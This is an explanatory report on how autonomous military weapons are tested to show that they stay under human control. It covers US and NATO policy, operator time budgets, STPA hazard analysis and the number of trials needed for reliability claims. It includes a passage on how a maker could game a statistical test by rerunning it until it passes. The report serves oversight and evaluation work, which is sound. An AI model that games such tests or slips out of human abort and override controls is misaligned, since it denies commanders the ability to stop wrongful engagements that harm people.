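# Testing autonomous military systems that must stay under human control: the evidence and what it can show

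## What autonomous military systems are and what their testing has to show

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once a person activates it, selects and carries out actions without step-by-step human commands. It may be a vehicle, a vessel, an aircraft or a fixed installation, armed or unarmed. An autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets in this way. The label depends on what the machine does, not how advanced it is. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a remote operator makes every decision about force for some military drones, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (AI).

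Armed forces that field autonomous systems promise that the systems will behave safely and securely and that people will stay in control of them. Both promises need evidence, and the testing methods that armed forces developed for crewed tanks and aircraft supply only part of it.

### Three examples

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. Its definitions appear in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person watches and can override them.

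An example of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a gun that defends a base against rockets, mortar shells and small drones. Its radar detects an incoming object, a computer calculates the path, and the gun fires. The crew has only seconds to respond to a mortar shell, so they switch on the automatic mode in advance, watch a screen, and stop the gun if something looks wrong. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a separate category for such weapons when they defend an installation with people in it against very fast or very numerous attacks. Weapons in this category are exempt from the senior approval that most autonomous weapons need if they aim at objects ("materiel targets").

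An attack drone is harder to classify. Its pilot steers by radio and video, and enemy jamming can cut the link. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the pilot has already picked the target, the drone acts as a semi-autonomous weapon, like a homing missile. If the link drops earlier and the drone finds its own target, it acts as an autonomous weapon, and nobody can call it back. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to find their own targets under Russian jamming. When a weapon has both modes, the US directive treats it as autonomous for approval, even if operators rarely use the autonomous mode. Once the link is lost, people control the drone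 only through the limits they set beforehand on area, time and kinds of target.

Another example is the uncrewed aircraft that flies beside a crewed one. The pilot gives it tasks, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, and it sets its own route and spacing. If it carries no weapons, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. But it can still collide with the aircraft next to it, and the pilot has to supervise it while flying the crewed aircraft.

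The terms are still disputed because of borderline cases like the drone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

### The vocabulary of testing

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose the specification for the base-defence gun requires it to stop firing within half a second of the operator pressing a stop button. Engineers can verify that by pressing the button many times and timing how quickly the gun stops. To validate the gun, they have to find out whether the button is useful to a crew who are also watching friendly helicopters come in to land. A gun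 that meets its specification can still fail validation if the specification is wrong.

Testing a system means gathering data on it under stated conditions, and evaluating it means judging that data against stated criteria. Armed forces usually divide test and evaluation into two stages. Engineers do developmental testing while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close as possible to actual service.

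A system's operating envelope is the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work (engineers also call it the operational design domain). For the gun, it might cover certain kinds of incoming object, a range of weather, and a sector of sky that friendly aircraft avoid. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a US order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A test inside the envelope is evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of robustness, which matters in combat because an enemy has every reason to push a weapon outside its envelope.

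### Why autonomy is hard to test

Testers of older equipment checked a truck's brakes and steering but not whether it could recognise a child in the road, because they could leave that to the driver. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the absence of such an operator as a key challenge. With no human in continuous control, the machine itself has to run what military writers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) in every setting it meets. Responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, who have to foresee what a good driver would have handled without thinking, write it down as a requirement and test it.

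Requirements for autonomous behaviour are hard to write. The guidebook describes the usual ones as too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective and untestable. Directive 3000.09, the top-level policy, calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, but its policy section does not define that confidence numerically. The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

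Learned components are harder to predict than conventional ones. An engineer can read a conventional control rule and work out what it will do at a temperature that nobody tested, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training examples and consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. The guidebook calls such a network a "black box" whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. The problem is worst under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in training or testing. A network that learned to recognise armoured vehicles in summer photographs may do well on every summer test and badly in snow, with no outward sign that its performance has dropped.

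More testing helps less than one might hope, because each feature that varies multiplies the number of conditions to test. A setting described by ten features (such as light, rain, ground cover and target speed), each with only three possible values, has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, not counting anything the enemy does.

A test result for an autonomous system may stop applying as the system and its surroundings change, and nobody can predict when. Units take the system to new terrain, developers update its software, and some systems go on learning in service. The enemy also looks for inputs that make the system fail, so its failures in war are not a random sample of those that could occur. The directive partly allows for such changes. An earlier approval no longer covers a weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially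 from what officials approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, a change in the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, also requires the weapon to be tested again.

The guidebook lists thirteen challenges. Six concern the machine and its surroundings: black-box components, learning in service, changing missions, exploitable vulnerabilities, integration with other systems, and the adequacy and coverage of tests. Four concern the means of testing: requirements, infrastructure, personnel and data. The other three are safety, ethics, and teaming between people and autonomous machines.

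### What human control means

Human control generally means people's ability to direct, limit and stop a system. Official texts use narrower wordings, and the differences affect what a tester would have to measure.

US policy requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

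NATO researchers use a different definition, under which people have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence the system. An officer who decides that the base-defence gun may run in automatic mode for one night over one sector has arguably exercised appropriate judgment in the American sense. To judge whether the crew had control in the NATO researchers' sense, one must also know what they could see, how many seconds they had, and whether pressing the button would have changed the outcome. A tester can try to measure these things. The American wording sets a standard for the commander's decision, but how to measure it must be worked out for each weapon.

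The two positions are closer than their wording suggests. The US directive also sets concrete requirements. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2026 White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the NATO researchers' idea. NATO's political principles, in turn, resemble the American text. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes them as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

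British policy refers to both human oversight and human control. The Cove cites "appropriate human oversight" from Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI. It also cites "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" from the wider policy framework. Forty-two states backed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN in September 2025. Campaigners generally regard meaningful human control as the stronger safeguard.

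### The rules in force in December 2026

The latest public US text is still the directive of January 2023, but two events in 2026 have made its status less certain.

There is no good evidence that the Pentagon's January memo on AI repealed the requirement for appropriate human judgment, though it may well have changed priorities inside the department. The memo promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back," as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contains the claim that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement, but later documents make that hard to accept. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement as current policy on 26 March. A Bloomberg report in June, published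 by The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, described it as the policy "at the moment", and the White House memorandum of the same month ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which presupposes that the directive was still in force.

The June order is the more serious source of doubt. It gave the department 90 days, until early September, to issue the update, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. The deadline has passed without public word of a new version or a delay. The 2023 text is therefore the best available statement of US policy, though a replacement may exist or be close. Congress has its own proposals, including a Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons, which *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes.

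Bloomberg reporters saw an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

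Military programs also do not always follow the rules in force. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, officials on four of them told the auditors that their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo that has less authority than a directive, but the officials were in a position to know about their own projects.

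In June, Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. The published phrases about oversight and context-appropriate involvement do not, on their face, require a human to choose every target, so practice might change without those words changing.

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which every member must consent to decisions. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, and that the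 United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. No new treaty rule is in force, but existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons: parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states adopt one, test data on predictability would become evidence of whether a weapon is legal.

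### Why evidence about the machine is not enough

The two promises require different evidence. For the first, the evidence has to show that the machine does what its specification requires inside its envelope and resists interference. For the second, it has to show that the people who command and operate the machine understand what it is doing and can change or stop it in time. Good evidence about the machine alone does not establish the second promise.

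Timing alone can leave a crew without control of a weapon that obeys every command. Suppose the base-defence gun obeys the stop button in every trial, but fires four seconds after it alerts the crew, who need six seconds to recognise a friendly helicopter. The gun would pass its test, but the crew would recognise the helicopter too late to stop the shot.

People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can grow as the machine improves. If *e* is the chance that the machine picks a wrong target, and *m* is the chance that the operator then fails to stop it, the chance of a wrongful engagement is *e* × *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine errs 1% of the time and the operator misses half of the errors. The chance of a wrongful engagement is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the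 machine improves and errs only 0.6% of the time, but the operator, who now seldom sees a mistake, misses 90% of them, the chance rises slightly to 0.006 × 0.9, or 0.54%. With the same operator, an error rate of 0.2% would lower it to 0.18%. The weapon would then be safer than it was at first but under less human control, because the operator would stop only one error in ten instead of one in two.

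Trials of the machine alone give an estimate of *e* but not of *m*, which depends on the operator, the interface, the workload and the machine's own record. Testers are also less well equipped to estimate *m*. The Pentagon's guidebook describes the department's models and measures of people working with autonomous machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

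## Turning human control into requirements that can be tested

Testers cannot pass or fail a weapon on "human control" until someone turns the phrase into requirements. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, defines requirements as statements about a product that are unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the customer to accept it. Both work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The Ministry of Defence sponsored their research, but the paper is not a statement of ministry policy.

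A NATO team developed six dimensions of human control. A person has control to the degree that they have freedom of choice, can change the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation, understand the state of the system, and can predict what it will do. A NATO research group then drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a gap that each project has to fill with a measurable value and an acceptance test. For many requirements, that test will probably mean watching users at work in a live or simulated setting.

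Filling in the brackets is the hard part, because the dimensions are matters of degree and a test needs a pass mark. Somebody has to decide how much time or understanding is enough for a particular weapon in a particular place. NATO's written scenarios are one way to work that out. If a project team sets the numbers late, it can choose ones that its system already meets.

### Conditions and measures

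Regrouping the six dimensions into five conditions helps with testing. The person must have the needed information, understand what the system will do, have time to act, and have the authority and means to act. The fifth condition is that the system carries out the person's command. It is listed separately because testing whether a stop button works is different from checking that the person has one. The measures below are illustrations, not an official list.

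| Condition | Possible measure | How a tester could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of nearby objects that the operator can name and place correctly | Freeze an exercise without warning, blank the screen and ask |
| Understanding | Share of wrong recommendations that the operator detects | Plant known errors in a long run of correct recommendations |
| Time | Seconds left once a slow but acceptable operator has acted | Time every step from detection to effect |
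| Authority and means | Share of operators who abort on their own decision when they should | Check the standing orders, then run cases in which a superior wants the shot |
| Obedience | Share of abort commands that take effect within the stated time | Send the command many times, including under jamming |

The detection rate in the second row means little without a count of false alarms. If a tester plants 10 errors in 100 recommendations, an operator who aborts everything will catch all 10 but also block 90 legitimate shots.

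All five conditions have to hold in the same engagement. If each holds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five hold in 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, of engagements. If failures are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 75%, if they never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Jamming, for instance, may delay both the information reaching the operator and the abort command. Testers therefore have to run whole engagements as well as measuring each condition separately.

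When a weapon falls far short of these conditions, its operator may have only "nominal human control", a term Boardman and McNeish take from the UN talks. Under nominal control, a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, and lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens.

### A time budget for one operator

In a hypothetical example, one operator supervises a system that uses small interceptor missiles to defend a base against drones. The radar detects an object 8 seconds before an interceptor would hit it. The system launches the interceptor automatically, and the operator can make it turn away if the object turns out to be friendly.

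The computer takes 2 seconds to process the radar signal and display the object. The operator takes 3 seconds to understand what it is and 1 second to decide. The command then spends 1 second on the data link, and the interceptor takes 0.5 seconds to turn away. The margin is what remains:

8 − (2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5 seconds

If jamming or heavy traffic increases the link delay from 1 second to 2, the margin falls to −0.5 seconds and the command arrives too late. Any link delay above 1.5 seconds makes the command late, even if the display, the operator and the interceptor all perform as planned. A link requirement of "under 2 seconds", which a communications engineer might consider reasonable, would therefore permit delays that are too long for this system.

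A second object that appears at the same moment reduces the margin more. The operator finishes with the first object 6 seconds after detection and needs another 4 seconds to understand the second and decide what to do. The link and the turn add 1.5 seconds, bringing the total to 11.5 seconds and the margin for the second object to −3.5 seconds. One operator can handle both only if the second appears at least 3.5 seconds after the first, or if the radar detects them much earlier. A system that passes every test with single drones may therefore not stay under human control when two arrive together.

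The 3 seconds for understanding is also an average. If the actual time is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the other steps stay fixed, the operator will need more than the available 3.5 seconds in about 31% of engagements. For 95% of aborts to arrive in time, the radar would have to detect objects about 9.1 seconds before impact. A requirement for time to intervene should therefore specify the percentage of engagements in which the operator must have enough time, because failures can be frequent even when the average margin is above zero.

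The designers could instead make the interceptor wait for the operator's consent. The operator would be no faster, but a slow decision would then leave the base exposed if the aircraft were a hostile drone, and spare the aircraft if it were a friendly helicopter. Commanders and lawyers should decide which error the system makes when time runs out, and they can use the time budget to work out how often that will happen.

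### Setting limits beforehand

Sometimes a person cannot realistically be given enough time to intervene. Boardman and McNeish list the usual causes: an enemy blocks communications, the required response is too fast, there are more systems than people can watch, or the information is too complex for a person to process. The only feasible form of control may then be to set limits in advance. For example, a commander might authorise the invented system to fire automatically only on small drones, within one 3-kilometre sector, for 30 minutes.

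Each limit needs its own test. For target type, testers present objects outside the permitted class, especially those that resemble it, such as large birds or the base's own drones. For area, they fly targets along the boundary and just across it while feeding the system small navigation errors. For duration, they let the authorisation expire during an engagement, while the link is down and after a restart. The Department of Defense guidebook describes general methods for such work, including boundary testing, which searches a model of the system for places where its behaviour changes sharply, and failure path testing, which subjects the system to crashes, slow networks and invalid inputs to see whether it fails safely.

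A limit can work perfectly and still give the commander little control if the commander does not know what may enter the sector. Under one of the NATO group's sample requirements, the system must give people the information they need to understand the likely future situation in which it will act without supervision. If helicopters cross the sector at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance of at least one crossing is about 5% during a 30-minute authorisation and 55% during an eight-hour one. The software limit may be equally reliable in both cases, but the commander must foresee far more when giving the longer authorisation.

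People disagree about whether limits of this sort amount to human control. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen, of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, thinks they do. He distinguishes "mission autonomy", the task and constraints that people set, from "platform autonomy", what the machine does within them. On his account, people who set good constraints control the weapon even if nobody can call it back. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) uses a philosophical argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a system without live supervision can still extend its user's will.

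The philosopher Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that people need no control afterwards. A person may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, but the weapon later selects the individual, possibly for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Schraagen replies that testing should have revealed any gap between what people intended and what the weapon does, and that commanders would not trust a weapon that showed one. This reply relies heavily on testing, yet in the same chapter he describes surprise in war as continuous and warns that test conditions may not represent conditions in use. Eggert's argument is stronger wherever the surroundings can change after launch. Limits set beforehand are most convincing when they are so tight that little can change, as with a short authorisation over an empty sector.

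Schraagen also reports a proposal by the engineer Mary Cummings for weapons used against targets that move or emerge during an operation. She would replace human control with human certification. Rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances, and it would need safeguards against cyberattack. This might well reduce wrongful engagements, but it would drop the requirement for human control and rely on the weapon behaving safely.

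### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

The time budget covers one way control can fail, an abort that arrives too late. Safety engineers look for others using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for the method, which treats safety as a control problem and so can find accidents in which no part breaks. It has four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the invented system, the losses are the death of a helicopter crew and a drone strike on the base. The hazards are an interceptor flying at a friendly aircraft and a hostile drone that no interceptor is pursuing.

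They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. Here the commander sets the operator's mode and limits, the operator can send an abort to the fire-control computer, and the computer launches and steers the interceptors. Feedback flows the other way, from radar to computer to display, and from the operator to the commander. Each controller acts on a picture, called a process model, of whatever it controls. Accidents often occur when that picture is wrong, according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*.

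The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) also uses to examine a neural-network controller. Applied to the operator's abort command, they give the following:

| How the command is unsafe | Example in the invented system | Requirement that follows |
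|---|---|---|
| Operator does not give it when needed | A helicopter enters the sector and the interceptor flies on | The display marks friendly aircraft within 2 seconds |
| Operator gives it when it does harm | A drone imitates a friendly signal and the operator spares it | The display shows what the identification rests on |
| Wrong time or order | The abort reaches the computer just before launch, and the computer discards it | The computer stores an early abort and applies it |
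| Too short or too long | A hold on firing stays in force after the helicopter has left | The display shows an active hold continuously |

The discarded early abort is the sort of fault that a time budget misses, since the operator was faster than the designers expected.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) looks for causes in the controller's inputs, its decision rule, its process model, its outputs and the feedback it receives. For example, an incoming operator might fail to abort because they believe the system is in manual, when a colleague switched it to automatic just before the shift changed. This can happen even if every component meets its specification. The analysts would then require the incoming operator to confirm the mode, and testers can check this by switching modes during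 a handover and asking the new operator which one is active.

STPA can also yield a list of test cases. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes an extension by Thomas that combines the variables in a controller's process model into tables of contexts. Suppose the mode can be automatic or manual, a friendly aircraft can be present, absent or uncertain, and the link can be normal, slow or down. Analysts then have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 contexts in which to consider the abort command, and they can mark the dangerous ones before anyone pays for range time.

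The best military example in the guidebook is a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. A team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control after it had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before it flew. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some concerned control directly, because the rules for handing over between person and machine were ambiguous in places and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have done so. The mandatory processes had therefore left gaps, but the result doesn't show that STPA finds more than other methods would, because the guidebook mentions no second team that spent the same effort on a different one.

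STPA's results are qualitative, and the analysis does not by itself estimate how likely a hazard is. It can identify shift handovers as something to test, for example, but only trials can show how often operators get the mode wrong. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results can also vary widely with the skill of the analysts and participating experts.

### How far experts agree on what to measure

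Expert opinion on meaningful human control is less settled than a list of conditions makes it look. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve specialists in the spring of 2024 to find out what they mean by the term. Four worked in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

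The researchers used repertory grids, a technique from psychology that draws out people's own categories. They described eight systems, including a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that hunts radars, a hypothetical mini-drone that kills people by facial recognition, and a software agent that spreads propaganda. They then showed each expert three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control, and how those two differed from the third. Each answer gave a scale, or "construct", such as one running from continuous control to control before launch. The expert then rated all eight systems on it from 1 to 5.

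The twelve experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped 111 of these by hand into 17 common constructs, none of which appeared in every interview. They measured the overlap between each pair of experts by dividing the number of constructs both had used by the number either had used. The average was 0.1755, about what two experts with ten constructs each would score if they shared three.

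It is easy to read too much into this low figure. The exercise asked people how systems differ, not what control requires. The researchers also gave everyone a diagram to encourage varied perspectives, and they know of no other repertory-grid study that used the measure, so they have no typical value to compare it with. The study had twelve participants, only one of them from the military, so it can't show what armed forces think.

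The ratings are more useful to a tester because they show where experts agree. Experts who raised the timing of control, lethality or the possibility of aborting tended to rate the systems similarly, with average standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The figure was 1.4 for trust, training and moral sensitivity, and 2.1 for whether the machine is part of a team. Experts therefore disagreed less about the concrete features, though the figure for aborting rests on only two mentions. This fits the approach of starting with time and obedience, because engineers and philosophers are likely to interpret those measurements the same way. It also suggests that a single score for "trust" would hide disagreement about what trust is. Van Diggelen and colleagues used the shared constructs to draw a map of design choices, which complements TNO's team design patterns for dividing work between people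 and machines.

### Borrowing the controllability rating from car safety

Car makers already rate a person's ability to prevent harm. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation. They rate how severe the injury could be, how often the situation occurs, and how controllable the malfunction would be. C0 covers events that are controllable in general. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. The three ratings determine how strict the component's safety requirements are, from level A to level D.

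Two publications give some support for looking to vehicles. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws lessons about controllability and system design from vehicle automation, and the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* uses experience with civilian autonomous systems to examine human control. Applied to weapons, the controllability rating would record what share of trained operators could prevent harm in a stated situation. The invented system, whose operator would abort in time in about 69% of engagements, would receive the worst rating, C3.

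The controllability scale transfers to weapons better than the rest of ISO 26262. The standard demands less of the machine when people can control its failures more easily. For a life-threatening failure in an everyday driving situation, a move from C3 to C2 reduces the required level from D to C. The same rule for weapons would let a manufacturer build a less dependable machine because an operator could catch its mistakes, and automation bias could then make the operator worse at catching them. ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, whereas a recognition program that runs as designed but mistakes a helicopter for a drone would fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448. Drivers nearly always want to avoid a crash, but an operator may have to weigh the risk of hitting a helicopter against the risk of letting an attack through, while an enemy tries to deceive them. Armed forces could adopt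 the percentages as a common way to report results without lowering the reliability they require of the machine.

### Whether an organisation's control can be measured

All these measures assess one person at a console, which several researchers think is the wrong focus. Schraagen notes that targeting may involve hundreds of people over months. He compares focusing only on the moment after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation caused. Boardman and McNeish trace control through law, procurement, design, training, mission planning and debriefing. They also warn that people may control each system separately but lose control of several systems working together. On this view, a whole organisation exercises control over time, and a pass rate for the abort command measures only a small part of it.

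In a hypothetical case from TNO, dozens of small armed drones attack a UN compound while villagers flee towards it (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*). The commander uses live video from her own drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above the villagers. When the video fails, she can keep firing blind, cease fire, or switch the defence to fully automatic. She knows that the automatic mode was designed not to attack drones above people, but that it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic. Her control at that moment rests mostly on decisions that others made long before, so timing her reactions would reveal little about it.

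They treat control as four nested loops (governance, design, configuration and operation), each with its own verification and validation. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) likewise divides a system into parts and links them to people and processes at different distances from the technology. An STPA diagram can extend the same way, from the hardware through the operator to management and regulators. This makes parts of the organisation testable. Testers can measure in an exercise how many hours pass between a unit's report of a wrong engagement and the order that switches off automatic mode everywhere. An auditor can check whether the person with authority to withdraw a weapon has ever received its test results.

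This answers part of the objection. TNO describes its method as still "heavily under research", and no institution yet exists to judge whether the people who set a system's goals and values represent everyone with a stake in them. No measurement will settle whether the commander at the compound weighed the refugees' lives correctly. Measurements are better at showing that control is missing than that it is present. If the margin for a second drone is −3.5 seconds, the operator cannot stop that interceptor, however good the governance is elsewhere. But a comfortable margin does not show whether the commander should have switched the system to automatic that night.

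## How much a given number of trials can prove

A system that passes every trial may still fail in use, and the number of trials limits what a tester can say about how often. Suppose a machine fails in any one trial with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. Its chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs a faultless run so long that a machine failing at rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it. For any confidence level *C*, that means (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*, or

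n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, apply this formula to driverless cars and give a longer version that allows for some failures.

In one written scenario, the maker of a tunnel robot claims a recognition accuracy of 99.95%. Here *p* is 0.0005, and by the formula a tester needs 5,990 trials without an error to support the claim at 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 9,500 trials in total.

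| Claimed success rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.95% | 5,990 | about 9,500 | about 12,600 |

"95% confidence" means that if the machine's failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the machine is good enough. A maker can exploit the 5% chance by repeating the test. A machine that errs at exactly 0.05% has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a maker who runs the whole test 14 times will more likely than not get at least one pass, and can then report only that.

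### Why evidence about operators is thinner

Suppose 40 operators each face one wrong recommendation and all 40 intervene in time. With *n* = 40, the formula gives *p* = 7.2%, so the true rate of failure to intervene in time could still be that high. If one of the 40 had been too late, the limit would be about 11%. To support a claim that operators intervene in time in 99.95% of cases, 5,990 operators would all have to succeed, whereas a recognition program can process that many stored images in an afternoon.

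Testers can run more trials with each person, but these add less information than trials with new people. An operator who misreads the display once may well misread it again, and one who has caught two planted errors starts looking for a third. Suppose each of the 40 operators faces ten wrong recommendations, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual correction for clustered samples, the 400 trials are worth about 73 independent ones. Even if there are no failures, the limit falls only to roughly 4%, whereas testing 400 different people would lower it to 0.7%.

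The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is to test whether its operator catches its errors. At 99.95% accuracy, one recommendation in 2,000 is wrong on average, so a realistic day of testing may include no errors. Testers can plant errors more often, but they are then testing someone who has learned to expect them. Evidence about human control is therefore usually weaker than evidence about the machine, and the difference probably grows as machines improve.

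Interventions in real use are also hard to score. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The same is true when an operator aborts. Testers who planted an error know whether the operator should have aborted, but in real use somebody has to reconstruct what the weapon would otherwise have done.

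### What the formula assumes

The formula requires that trials be independent, that test conditions match the conditions of use, and that the system not change. Real tests only partly meet these requirements.

A program that classifies 5,990 video frames from 60 drives has had closer to 60 trials than 5,990, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Salako and Muhammad accept that successive decisions by driving software are at best approximately independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more cautious limits for tests that may be correlated.

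Counting all failures together can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad describe a log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record only that there were four failures. They show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. For a base-defence weapon, the coarser log would count a missed drone and a misidentified helicopter as the same kind of failure, although commanders are unlikely to accept both at the same rate.

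Distribution shift can do far more damage. Suppose a recognition program errs 0.01% of the time in ordinary conditions and 20% of the time in snow. Snow makes up 2% of real use, but the tests contain none. The real error rate is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0041

or 0.41%, about eight times the claimed 0.05%. Snow accounts for about 98% of the errors. Yet the program has a 55% chance of getting through 5,990 snow-free trials without a single one, and further trials of the same kind would only confirm how good it is in fine weather. If the tests had included snow in the right proportion, about 120 trials would have taken place in it and about 24 of those would have gone wrong.

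The 2% error rate can also change in war. If smoke affects the program as badly as snow does, and the enemy uses smoke in half of all engagements, the rate rises to 10%.

Testers can estimate a failure rate for each situation, then weight these rates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall rate. *CUBICS* (2026) applies this approach to safety-critical learned components. A commander could then recalculate the overall rate when the weather or the enemy's tactics change. But the method gives no estimate for situations the testers did not list, and each listed situation needs its own trials. For example, 120 trials in snow without a failure show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 2.5%.

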